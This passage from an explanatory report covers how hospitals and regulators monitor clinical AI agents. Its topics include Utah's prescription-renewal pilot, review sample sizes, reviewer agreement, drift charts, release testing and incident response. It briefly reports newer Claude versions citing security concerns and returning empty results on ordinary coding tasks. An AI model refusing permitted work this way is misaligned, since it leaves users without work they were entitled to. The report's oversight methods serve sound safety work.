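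The bound is an upper limit, so the real rate may be far lower. It also assumes that the sample contains no errors. One error in 250 reviews raises it to about 1.9%, and two raise it to about 2.5%.

Several things can make the bound too low. If nurses notice only 80% of errors, 250 reviews count as about 200, and the bound is 1.5%. An average can also hide a higher error rate in one group of patients. If only ten of the 250 callers spoke Spanish, the agent could still be failing about a quarter of Spanish speakers. The bound also applies only to the version of the agent that the nurses heard. If the vendor rewrites the instructions every month, reviewing 20 calls a day gives only 600 reviews of each version, for a bound of 0.5%. After a small edit, reviews of the old version still provide some evidence about the new one, but it's hard to know how much.

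### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing how much physician review an agent needs. Doctronic, a US company with an AI health assistant, built an agent that renews prescriptions. In October 2025, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against it for 12 months. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

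A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The agent checks Surescripts, a US prescription network, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If it finds no problems, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The approved list had about 190 drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

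| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the renewal has gone out |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement set the number at 250 patients in total. Utah has since changed that requirement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to phase 2, and the office must approve the move.

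Reviewing 250 cases in each drug group is a clear improvement over reviewing 250 across all 190 drugs. The latter would average fewer than two cases per drug, so reviewers would probably miss a fault that affected only one drug. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals in the first phase. Reviewers could still miss a fault in a large group. For example, aspirin and apixaban are in the same class, and aspirin could account for most of its 250 cases, leaving few that involve apixaban.

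The review requirement for phase 2 is less clear. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, while the agreement requires physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients. A thousand reviews that found no errors would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.3%, compared with 3% for a hundred.

A percentage is an odd way to set the sample size for phase 3, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases reviewed. At 5%, a company with 1,000 monthly renewals would review 50 cases, enough to put the bound at about 6%. With 100,000 renewals it would review 5,000, which would be much stronger evidence but might be more than it needs.

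### What the first five months showed

The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

A second physician then looked at the cases where the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because no second physician checked the 91% of renewals that the first had approved. If second physicians had objected to 9% of those too, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the recommended renewals.

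The choice of figure matters because Utah has set pass marks for other companies. Legion Health's agent, which renews psychiatric medicines, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. For newer pilots that start treatments, two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the agent needs at least 95% agreement. Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Its agent would meet the 95% standard only on the second figure, and would fail Legion's 98% standard on both.

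Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems when the sample is small. Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 (1.6%), a result consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.7%.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, although the state has started an independent evaluation. They also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, which is a more basic limitation. If the agent never asked about a recent fall, the physician might approve a blood thinner on the same incomplete history, and the approval would count as agreement. Detecting such omissions requires information from another source. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's record from an in-person provider.

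Disagreement doesn't mean that a patient was harmed. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as none, minor or minor to moderate. Outside testers found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

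Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, called its AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", Becker's Hospital Review reports. No sample of cases could support that claim. The company also told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Even if that figure is accurate, the upper bound on the mismatch rate is about 1.8%, and treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription.

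### Criticism of the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment, for example to adjust a dose or spot a new drug interaction.

State officials refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to review the data with them, and the two sides later set up a working group. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said the company was following the process as designed, according to News From The States.

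The state's reply is a good answer about the first phase, but it doesn't settle whether 250 reviews are enough to justify less supervision later. The American College of Physicians objects to any renewal without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request may be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. If so, reviewers who sample completed renewals could miss much of the harm unless they also check what the patient needed besides the drug.

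*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the safeguards as meaningful. Michelle Mello of Stanford, also writing in that journal, warned that a vendor may change a tool considerably after approval without facing the same scrutiny again, TechTarget reports. The warning already applies to Doctronic, which can tune its system to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious, Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare. The state says it is in no hurry for that change. If Doctronic makes it, physicians should review a new set of cases, because the old ones came from a more cautious agent.

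### When reviewers disagree

An error rate also depends on who grades the cases. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more. They add that doctors disagreed about pneumonia, breast biopsies and psychiatric diagnoses long before they began grading AI.

Suppose two nurses each grade the same 1,000 calls for the phone agent. Each finds 20 problem calls, but they have only ten in common. The nurses gave the same grade to 980 calls, so their agreement is 98%. Most of that comes from easy calls, however. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

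kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each nurse picked 2% of calls at random, they would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The vendor could report three error rates from the same calls. The rate is 1% if both nurses must see a problem, 2% if only one nurse's grades count, and 3% if either nurse's objection is enough. Someone has to choose the rule before seeing the results. For a missed emergency, counting either nurse's objection seems right, at least until a third clinician has listened to the call.

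The Utah figures allow a rough version of the same calculation if a request for more information counts as a vote against renewal and "too cautious" counts as a vote for it. On that basis, the physicians and the agent agreed on about 85% of cases. Since each favoured renewal in nearly three-quarters of cases, chance alone would produce about 61% agreement. Kappa is therefore about 0.61, which is decent agreement but far from enough to treat the physicians and the agent as interchangeable.

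State officials told the licensing board that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides. The slides don't give either rate of agreement. If clinicians often disagree with each other, matching their rate would be a low standard.

Hospitals can reduce some of this disagreement with written criteria and worked examples. "Did the patient mention a symptom on the emergency list, and did a nurse join the call?" leaves much less to personal judgment than "Was the handover appropriate?" Reviewers should grade each call separately before they discuss it, and the hospital should keep their first grades, because a confident senior nurse could sway the others and hide their disagreement.

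### Is it safer to approve every output?

Reviewers can approve outputs before they affect patients, as Doctronic's physicians do in the first phase, or audit a sample afterwards. Approval can protect the patient whose case is under review, while an audit of a renewal that went out last month mostly protects later patients. Approval seems safer as long as the reviewer checks each output properly.

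Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough. Joyce and colleagues mention overreliance as a risk with tools built on language models, because the output sounds authoritative even when it is uncertain. Evidence from routine use is hard to interpret. In the scribe study by Taylor and colleagues, for example, many of the notes that physicians left unedited probably needed no changes.

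Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of the renewals and 31% of the referrals, so they were not approving everything. But they were working in the first months of a pilot that state officials and the press were watching closely, and their attention might fade once they had approved thousands of sound renewals. Neither the scribe study nor the Utah pilot measured automation bias directly, because that requires knowing which outputs were wrong and whether the physicians would have avoided those mistakes without the software.

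The approval record alone can't show whether physicians are paying less attention. Suppose an agent gets 2% of renewals wrong and physicians catch half of the mistakes. The record shows 99% agreement, and 1% of patients get a wrong renewal. If the physicians tire and catch only a quarter of the mistakes, agreement rises to 99.5%, but 1.5% of patients get a wrong renewal. A manager who saw only the agreement rate would think the agent had improved.

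One way to check whether a physician's approval stops the agent's mistakes is to add cases with known mistakes to the physician's queue and block them from reaching a pharmacy. If the physician catches 15 out of 20, approval is probably stopping about three-quarters of mistakes of that kind. Another way is to hide the agent's recommendation for some randomly chosen cases until the physician has made a decision. This takes longer, but it measures agreement more fairly than asking the physician to confirm an answer already on the screen.

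Approval is less practical for the phone agent, because a nurse would have to listen live and approve every sentence before the patient heard it. The nurse could just as well make the call. The hospital could still require approval for a few actions that can wait, such as adding a newly reported drug to the medicines list. It has to monitor the conversation itself with automatic checks and nurses who listen to a sample of calls afterwards.

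## How is a change in an agent's behaviour noticed?

Automatic checks and nurses' reviews produce new numbers every day, and most of the variation in those numbers does not reflect a change in the agent's behaviour. To notice a real change, a hospital needs a record of how the agent normally behaves and a rule for how far a number can change before someone investigates.

To notice a change in an agent's behaviour, a hospital needs a starting measurement from its own patients. The Epic sepsis model, an older risk score for a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before outside researchers published a test in 2021. The researchers found that it missed many cases and raised frequent false alarms (Bhagavathula and Williams, 2026, *Making AI Safety Routine*). The model may have got worse over time or performed badly from its first day, and a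 hospital without its own starting measurement couldn't have told which.

### Where a change can come from

| Cause | Example for the phone agent | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients or clinical practice | Surgeons start sending hip patients home a day earlier | The hospital |
| Edits to the agent's instructions or tools | The vendor shortens the instructions to make calls quicker | The vendor |
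| A new model | The supplier puts a newer model behind the same name | The supplier |
| Changes in the hospital's software | An upgrade moves the medicines list, and the agent receives an empty one | The hospital's IT staff |
| Users who adapt | Patients learn that the words "chest pain" bring a nurse to the phone | The nurses, perhaps |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) separates data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the right output for the same input. If hip patients start going home earlier, that is data drift. An example of concept drift is a new guideline under which people on a certain blood thinner should report any bruise. Concept drift is harder to notice because the agent behaves as it did before, and charts of its behaviour will show no change. Only a reviewer who knows the new guideline will see that the old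 advice is now wrong.

Some causes are easy to overlook because people don't think of them as changes to the agent. Flanders and colleagues list new scanning protocols and replaced devices among the usual causes of drift in radiology software. Similarly, a new phone system that alters the sound quality, and therefore the transcript, could cause drift in the phone agent. The hospital and the vendor should keep one dated log of all such changes, so that an engineer who sees a shift in a chart can check what changed shortly before it.

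The automated judge can change too. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest regularly having the judge rescore a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its scores on those cases change, the judge has changed. If they hold steady while the scores on live calls fall, the cause is more likely the agent or its callers. Fixed cases can't show whether the judge still scores this month's calls accurately, so nurses have to grade fresh calls as well.

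### What researchers have measured

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine model suppliers document changes to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version that a customer could lock in place. Only two listed the exact version that each general name currently referred to. One name from DeepSeek, a Chinese supplier, covered ten releases in 19 months, so a vendor using that name could have had its model replaced repeatedly while its own code stayed the same. No supplier gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety report. The study relied on public documents and a single scorer, and it did not measure how much the models' behaviour changed.

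*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) looked at behaviour in a small manual test of several versions of Anthropic's Claude on coding tasks. Some newer versions cited security concerns and returned an empty result where an older one had produced the data. One version wrote a program in the wrong language. It also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper presents this as a sign of an unannounced change by the supplier, but a single failure could also be due to chance.

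The clearest measured change in a clinical product is reported in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), which scored successive versions of a system that writes clinical notes. When the developers moved to newer models, the median score rose to about 95%, and the lower quartile rose from 50–58% to about 81%. A drop of that size would be alarming. The team could measure the change only because it had kept the same test cases throughout.

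None of these cases shows an update harming a patient, but few researchers have been looking. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) reviewed 49 papers on health care agents from October 2023 to June 2025 and found no drift detection or mitigation in 48 of them. They rated the exception, Hippocratic AI's Polaris, as partial, but under their scoring rules a system could earn that rating by training on varied examples, without any monitoring for drift. The survey is poor evidence about what commercial vendors do, because it covers research papers, and a prototype that never goes into service has little opportunity to drift. The gap isn't limited to health care. Of the 262 papers on testing agents that Mirto and colleagues collected, only 14 dealt mainly with whether behaviour stays acceptable over time.

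### The control chart

Suppose the phone agent normally hands 4% of its 10,000 daily calls to a person, including callers who simply ask for one. Chance alone will move that figure from day to day. If every call had the same 4% chance of a handover, the standard deviation of the daily rate would be:

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 10,000) = 0.00196, or about 0.2 percentage points

A control chart plots the daily rate against two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. Here the limits are about 3.4% and 4.6%. A stable agent, whose rate varies only by chance, would cross one of them about once a year. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reports that manufacturers developed these charts and that hospitals now use them widely.

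In practice these limits are too narrow, because calls don't all have the same chance of a handover. Patients called on Monday may have gone home just before a weekend with no clinic open. A heatwave makes many people dizzy at once, and a new customer may have sicker patients. If two months of records showed that the daily rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about one ordinary day in four would fall outside the limits, and the staff who get the alerts would soon stop reading them.

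Limits based on the real variation would be 2.5% and 5.5%. The vendor can narrow them again by comparing Mondays with Mondays and plotting each hospital separately. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that research on concept drift discusses this ordinary variation little or not at all. A vendor that adopts a ready-made drift detector should therefore first try it on a few quiet weeks of its own data and count the alarms.

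The chart also can't show whether a fall in handovers is good or bad, so someone has to listen to calls to find out.

### Catching a slow decline

Wide limits prevent false alarms but hide small, lasting changes. Suppose an edit to the instructions lowers the handover rate from 4% to 3.5%, or 50 fewer handovers a day. If the chart's lower limit is 2.5%, it has about a 2% chance of raising an alarm on any given day, so the change takes an average of 44 days to detect.

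A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, is much quicker because it adds up small deviations. To watch for a fall in the phone agent's handover rate, the vendor would calculate a running total each day:

today's total = yesterday's total + (4 − today's rate) − 0.25

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The 0.25 is an allowance that stops ordinary low days from building up, and it is half the drop the vendor wants to catch. The alarm sounds when the total passes 2.5, which is five times the daily standard deviation. The table shows an example for the ten days after the edit.

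| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover rate (%) | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Running total | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 2.90 |

No single day's rate comes near the 2.5% limit on the ordinary chart, but the running total passes its threshold on day 10, which is roughly the average delay for a drop of this size. A stable agent would set off a false alarm about once every two and a half years if each day's rate were independent of the last. That assumption is optimistic, since a flu outbreak can affect the rate for weeks. A second running total, with the signs reversed, detects a rise.

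*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that a CUSUM has to restart after each alarm. According to the paper, a moving average that gives recent days more weight is more convenient and about as good.

The threshold matters more than the choice of chart. *KAISEN* (2026) used a CUSUM to watch for a growing gap in a clinical risk model's performance between Medicaid or uninsured patients and those with commercial insurance. It introduced the drift artificially and tried three thresholds over 48 runs. The highest threshold produced no false alarms, but the paper warns that a high threshold can let a degraded model keep scoring patients while the CUSUM's total builds up. It recommends no default. A hospital has to weigh the clinical harm of a delay against the time it takes to investigate a false alarm, then set the threshold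 using its own stable data. For the phone agent, the threshold for missed chest pain should be much lower than the one for needless transfers.

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose running a CUSUM on how often clinicians disagree with the automated judge when they audit calls. Statisticians have retrospectively applied related methods to deaths after heart surgery in Bristol and deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works for automated judges, but it would use grades that the hospital already collects.

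### Why charts miss rare harm

Charts work well for handovers, because the agent makes hundreds of them a day, but less well for serious mistakes, which are much rarer. If nurses review 200 random calls a day and the share with a serious problem doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, the average number they find rises only from 0.4 to 0.8 a day. They would find no serious problems on 67% of days before the change and on 45% after it.

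Adding up a month of reviews makes the change easier to detect, but it takes time. The change raises the expected monthly count from 12 to 24. The alarm threshold, three standard deviations above 12, is about 22, so the chart has roughly a 60% chance of raising an alarm at the end of the month. By then the agent has mishandled about 600 more calls than it would have without the change. A CUSUM chart could raise the alarm somewhat sooner, but the small sample limits how quickly any chart can detect the change.

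Nurses could instead check every call that the automated judge flags. If the judge catches 90% of serious problems, the number of serious problems nurses confirm would double from 18 to 36 a day, and a control chart would probably show the increase on the first day. These checks would take about 36 hours of nursing time a day, and they would miss a new fault that the judge doesn't detect.

If an update makes the agent ignore black stools, a test call about them will probably fail that night, however few real patients mention them. For rare emergencies that somebody has thought of, test calls are much better at detecting such a change than any chart of live calls.

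### Testing a change before patients meet it

A chart can show a problem only after patients have spoken to the changed agent. Change control, the process of deciding which changes go live and how, can stop many faults earlier.

The vendor should first ask the supplier for an exact model version, never a general name, and give each combination of model, instructions, tools and speech software its own release number. Even then, the agent's behaviour can depend on which service hosts the model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. They also found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September. A vendor whose model is retired may therefore be able to keep using it for a few months by switching hosts, as long as it also tests the agent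 on the new host.

Regression tests put the same cases through the old and new versions. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often the type of outcome changes:

*D* = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

For the phone agent, the outcome might be "continue the call" or "hand over to a nurse". Suppose that on 100 test calls the new version hands over three calls that the old one continued, and continues three that the old one handed over. The total number of handovers is the same, but six outcomes changed, so *D* is 6%. A nurse should read all six calls, as some of the changes may be improvements. *RADE* adds that *D* can't detect different advice within the same type of outcome, so someone also has to grade what the agent said. Because a model's answers vary by chance, the vendor should first compare the old version with itself. If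 *D* is already 4% without any change, a result of 6% is only weak evidence that the new version behaves differently.

*RADE* also recommends testing on new cases alongside the fixed set. When the model and the instructions both change, *AI Assurance* (2026) advises testing each change separately before testing them together. This takes longer, but otherwise an engineer who sees a failure won't know which change to undo. The paper also recommends running the tests continuously, since a supplier may alter a model without announcing it.

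The next step is shadow running, in which the new version receives real calls and drafts replies that nobody hears, while the old version speaks to the patient. This exposes the new version to real accents and background noise at no risk to patients. However, shadow running can test a phone agent only one reply at a time. If the old version asks about sleep when the new one would have asked about bleeding, the patient's answer doesn't show how the new version's conversation would have gone.

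A staged release then gives the new version a small share of real calls. If software randomly assigns it 1,000 of the 10,000 daily calls, the day of the week and the weather affect both versions equally, which removes much of the variation that made the control chart's limits wide. After ten days, a difference of about 0.6 percentage points in the handover rate would be detectable. Serious mistakes remain hard to see because, at the usual rate, 1,000 calls contain only about two a day. Nurses should therefore spend much of their reviewing time on the new version's calls during this stage.

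Oberst, Liang and Lipton, in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, describe how Abridge, a US company that sells an AI scribe, releases updates. Clinicians compare notes from the old and new systems without knowing which is which. A statistical method allows the comparison to end as soon as the result is clear, without raising the risk of a false positive. A small group of specially trained clinicians then uses the new version before the company considers a wider release. Throughout, Abridge tracks star ratings and how much clinicians edit the notes. Abridge says on its engineering blog that it also checks live notes continually for drift, but it gives no results. The process looks sound for a scribe, but a vendor of phone agents would have to replace the most useful signal, clinicians' edits, because patients don't correct the agent's words before they take effect.

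Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance for rollback, which means returning to the previous version. They advise rolling back a release when clinical performance falls short, even if the automated judge's scores have improved. They also recommend that teams verify their fallback before release. For the phone agent, this includes checking that the old version still works with the hospital's current software, which may have changed since that version was last used.

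### Should hospitals monitor abilities or tools?

So far, each agent has had its own charts and tests. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach will not scale and that hospitals should mainly monitor abilities that many tools share, such as summarising, translating or refusing unsafe requests. They call this capability-based monitoring.

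A conventional sepsis score is trained on one population's records, so its performance is likely to decline as the patient population changes. A general-purpose language model wasn't trained for a single task in a single population, so a hospital can't assume the same decline. The model may still behave differently with different patients, in ways that are hard to predict. If several tools use the same model to summarise, they may all share a weakness in summarising.

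Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses the same model in three tools, which write discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Pooling the reports shows that the omissions happen when the input is very long, and one fix solves the problem in all three tools.

The example is plausible, but the benefit depends on where the fault is. Suppose nurses review 100 outputs a week from each of the three tools, and 2% of outputs normally contain omissions. The table shows the chance of an alarm within a week if that rate rises to 5%, with alarm limits set three standard deviations above normal.

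| Where omissions rise | Three separate charts, at least one alarm | One pooled chart |
|---|---|---|
| All three tools | About 55% | About 64% |
| One tool | About 23% | About 7% |
| Nowhere (false alarm) | About 1% | Under 0.5% |

Pooling gives a modest advantage when all three tools get worse, and it produces fewer false alarms. An alarm on the pooled chart also points towards a shared cause, whereas a single alarm on a separate chart would probably send engineers looking for a fault in that tool. But if only one tool gets worse, the two unchanged tools dilute the signal, and the pooled chart usually misses it. A hospital can draw both kinds of chart from the same 300 reviews.

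Pooling also requires knowing which tools share a model, and vendors may not disclose this. Even if they do, good performance on each ability doesn't guarantee a safe agent. The phone agent could summarise a call perfectly and still fail to fetch a nurse, and a chart of how well it summarises would not show that failure.

Kellogg and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatment with no human in the loop, still need their own monitoring, though they expect these to be a minority. The phone agent probably belongs in that group, because patients act on what it tells them before any clinician checks it. Capability-based monitoring is more convincing for a hospital's dozens of lower-risk tools, which would otherwise get almost no attention.

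Kellogg and colleagues recommend checking related models when a weakness is found in one. If a hospital's phone agent starts leaving symptoms out of its reports after a model update, the hospital should test every other tool that summarises with the same model, starting with the one that writes discharge summaries.

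## What happens when monitoring finds a problem?

When monitoring finds that an agent has missed a warning symptom, a nurse should phone the patient before anyone looks for the cause. The hospital and the vendor then search for other patients whose symptoms the agent missed, stop it from repeating the mistake, find out why it happened and decide when to restart the agent. Most of these steps go badly unless someone has settled the details in advance, such as who may switch the agent off on a weekend.

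Suppose the vendor shortens the phone agent's instructions on a Thursday night. At nine the next Tuesday morning, a nurse at one hospital listens to a call from the day before. A man who takes a blood thinner told the agent that his stools "look like tar", a warning sign of bleeding, but the agent went on to ask about his appetite.

### Who decides, and how fast

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to plan before launch how they would pause or disable a tool, what would replace it and when senior leaders should hear about a problem. They don't suggest specific times or cover how to contact patients or when to restart the tool. The table adds these details for the phone agent, using illustrative times.

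| Step | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Hand the call to a nurse | Automatic checks, without waiting for a person | Seconds, while the patient is on the line |
| Phone the patient | Nurse on duty at the hospital | Within an hour of the discovery |
| Grade the severity | Vendor's clinical safety lead, then the hospital's patient safety office | First grade within an hour, final grade after the review |
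| Search for other affected patients | Vendor's clinical safety lead | First results within two hours, all calls within a day |
| Pause the agent or return to the old version | The clinical safety lead or the hospital's clinical owner, either one alone | Minutes after a second case |
| Switch to a manual process | Hospital's clinical owner | The same day |
| Review the root cause | Hospital's patient safety office, with the vendor | Starts the next day, takes one or two weeks |
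| Correct the fault | Vendor's engineers, with approval from the hospital's technical owner | Days |
| Restart | Hospital's AI governance team | When the corrected version has passed its tests |

A handover during the call is the best outcome, but only if a nurse picks up. If nobody answers within a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, the agent should try a second nurse and, if that fails, tell the patient to ring the emergency number. The vendor should count a handover as complete only once a nurse has spoken to the patient. In the man's case, none of the automatic checks recognised "tar", so the response starts a day late.

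### Reaching the patients

The hospital should make the follow-up call, because it has the man's records and he knows its name. The nurse asks about his symptoms, sends him to the emergency department if necessary, and tells him that the agent should have passed him to a nurse the day before. If he doesn't answer, someone has to keep trying and, if that fails, call his emergency contact.

The first severity grade should reflect how much harm the mistake could do. If the man turns out to be well, that was luck, and the same mistake could still harm the next patient. The final grade can also record what happened to him.

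The vendor now has to search the roughly 40,000 calls made in the four days since the edit. Software should search the transcripts for any mention of stools or bleeding, including likely speech recognition errors. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own symptom reports, because the same fault probably kept the symptom out of them. If the search finds 400 calls and a nurse needs three minutes to read the relevant passage in each, ten nurses can check them all in two hours.

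They find 30 calls, including the man's, in which a patient described a warning sign and no nurse joined the call. One of the others came from the same hospital. If the search caught 90% of such calls, it missed about three. The hospitals could reach those patients by texting a list of warning signs and a phone number to every patient on a blood thinner whom the agent has called since Friday.

### Pausing the agent without abandoning its patients

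This hospital's monitoring plan requires pausing a type of call after a second miss of the same kind within a week, so the first new case the search finds is enough. Waiting for the search to finish would expose more patients to the same error.

A narrow pause would stop calls to patients on blood thinners and let the rest continue. That makes sense if the fault is limited to bleeding, but by mid-morning on Tuesday nobody knows whether the edit also made the agent miss chest pain. A full pause is safer until an engineer has checked, as long as somebody else makes the calls. At the rates Hippocratic AI reported for its own calls, about four patients at this hospital would need an immediate transfer to a nurse over five days, and without a call they might not get help.

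Going back to Wednesday's version may be quicker than either kind of pause. An engineer can give the man's exact words to the old and new versions 20 times each. If the old version fetches a nurse 19 times and the new one four times, the edit almost certainly caused the problem, and the vendor can undo it before anyone knows exactly why. The vendor can't go back if the model supplier has replaced the underlying model and retired the old one.

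During a full pause, phoning 300 patients a day for ten minutes each would take 50 hours, plus the time spent dialling people who don't answer. That would require more than six nurses on eight-hour shifts. Few hospitals have six spare nurses, so the substitute process needs a priority list. If 30 of the 300 take blood thinners, one nurse can phone them in five hours, and the hospital can text the others. The clinical owner also needs a list of everything the agent had promised but not finished, such as a call back on Wednesday or a message to a pharmacy, because these promises are easy to forget when the agent goes offline.

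### Finding the cause and restarting

The edit caused the agent's failure, but reviewers also have to explain why nothing stopped it. Suppose the hospital's 100 test calls all used the phrase "black stools", and the automated judge's symptom list did too. Neither check would then cover other ways of describing the symptom, and the vendor would not fix that by only restoring the deleted instructions.

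The nurse's discovery was also lucky. Two of the hospital's 1,200 calls since Friday contained the fault, and nurses listened to 80 of the 1,200, so they had about a 13% chance of hearing at least one of the two.

The correction should therefore include new test calls, based on the words the 30 patients used, and new criteria for the judge. Someone must also correct the 30 patients' records. Each contains a symptom report that doesn't mention bleeding, and a doctor who reads it later would have no reason to doubt it.

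Live calls can't show that the new version is safe, because too few patients mention bleeding. The vendor could instead run 300 varied test conversations in which the patient describes it. If the agent fetches a nurse in all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for conversations like those. The governance team should decide whether to restart. The vendor is losing income, and the clinical owner wants the nurses back on the ward, so both have a reason to restart too soon.

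### How Duke Health reviews AI events

Duke Health staff report AI problems through the safety reporting system they already use, so a nurse doesn't need to learn a second form or decide which one applies. Fleisher and Economou-Zavlanos (2024) had argued for building on hospitals' existing safety systems in *Artificial Intelligence Can Be Regulated Using Current Patient Safety Procedures and Infrastructure*.

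In the process Joyce and colleagues describe, an AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the ordinary review when staff flag AI's involvement in an event. They work with the tool's clinical owner and model owner to find the root cause. The clinical reviewer records the event's details, severity, cause and mitigation steps, along with its potential for harm, even if nobody was hurt. The two owners then carry out the fix. Severe events are escalated to the leaders of AI governance.

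If Duke used the phone agent, people who know about blood thinners and people who can read a trace would review the man's case in the same meeting. They would still need to get the trace from the vendor.

Problems that aren't safety events go on a separate list. Nicoleta Economou of Duke described an inbox for them in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. Joyce and colleagues say the list covers usability, fairness and poor fit with staff's workflow. A complaint that the agent calls during dinner clearly belongs there. It is harder to place a complaint that the agent can't understand a patient's accent, because failing to understand that patient's report of chest pain would be a safety problem. Whoever manages the list should move such complaints to safety reporting without waiting for an injury.

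Duke's dashboards show trends in issues, safety events and high-severity events by tool and location. They also separate harm, mitigated harm and near misses. Duke normalises the counts, presumably by how much staff use each tool. Raw counts would make a phone agent with six events in 9,000 calls look worse than a tool with three events in 500 uses, although the agent's rate is a ninth as high.

A rising count may only mean that staff have become better at reporting. If near misses rise while harm stays flat, better reporting is the likelier explanation. Joyce and colleagues don't give Duke's counts, so it's hard to tell how often staff use the flag.

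### Why staff and patients leave AI out of their reports

Duke's flag works only if the reporter knows that AI played a part. Suppose the man with tar-like stools had gone to the emergency department on Monday night. The doctor would have seen a patient on a blood thinner with a bleed, which is a well-known side effect. That doesn't look like an error, so the doctor would treat him and file no report. If someone did file one, they would probably name the drug rather than the AI.

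Joyce and colleagues give several reasons for this kind of mistake. Staff may not know that a tool they use contains AI, and frequent software updates can change its risks without their noticing. Training is uneven, and clinicians differ in how much they trust AI. A clinician who trusts a tool will naturally look elsewhere for the cause of a problem. A speaker quoted by Healthcare Innovation similarly said that people may connect an event with "something completely different".

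Safety reporting was incomplete long before AI. The Fierce Healthcare op-ed *Our patients deserve better safety reporting. AI could be the answer* attributes this to time pressure, competing priorities and the difficulty of spotting patterns across thousands of interactions. That difficulty matters most for an agent, because one missed symptom looks like bad luck, and only a person who sees several can tell that they have the same cause.

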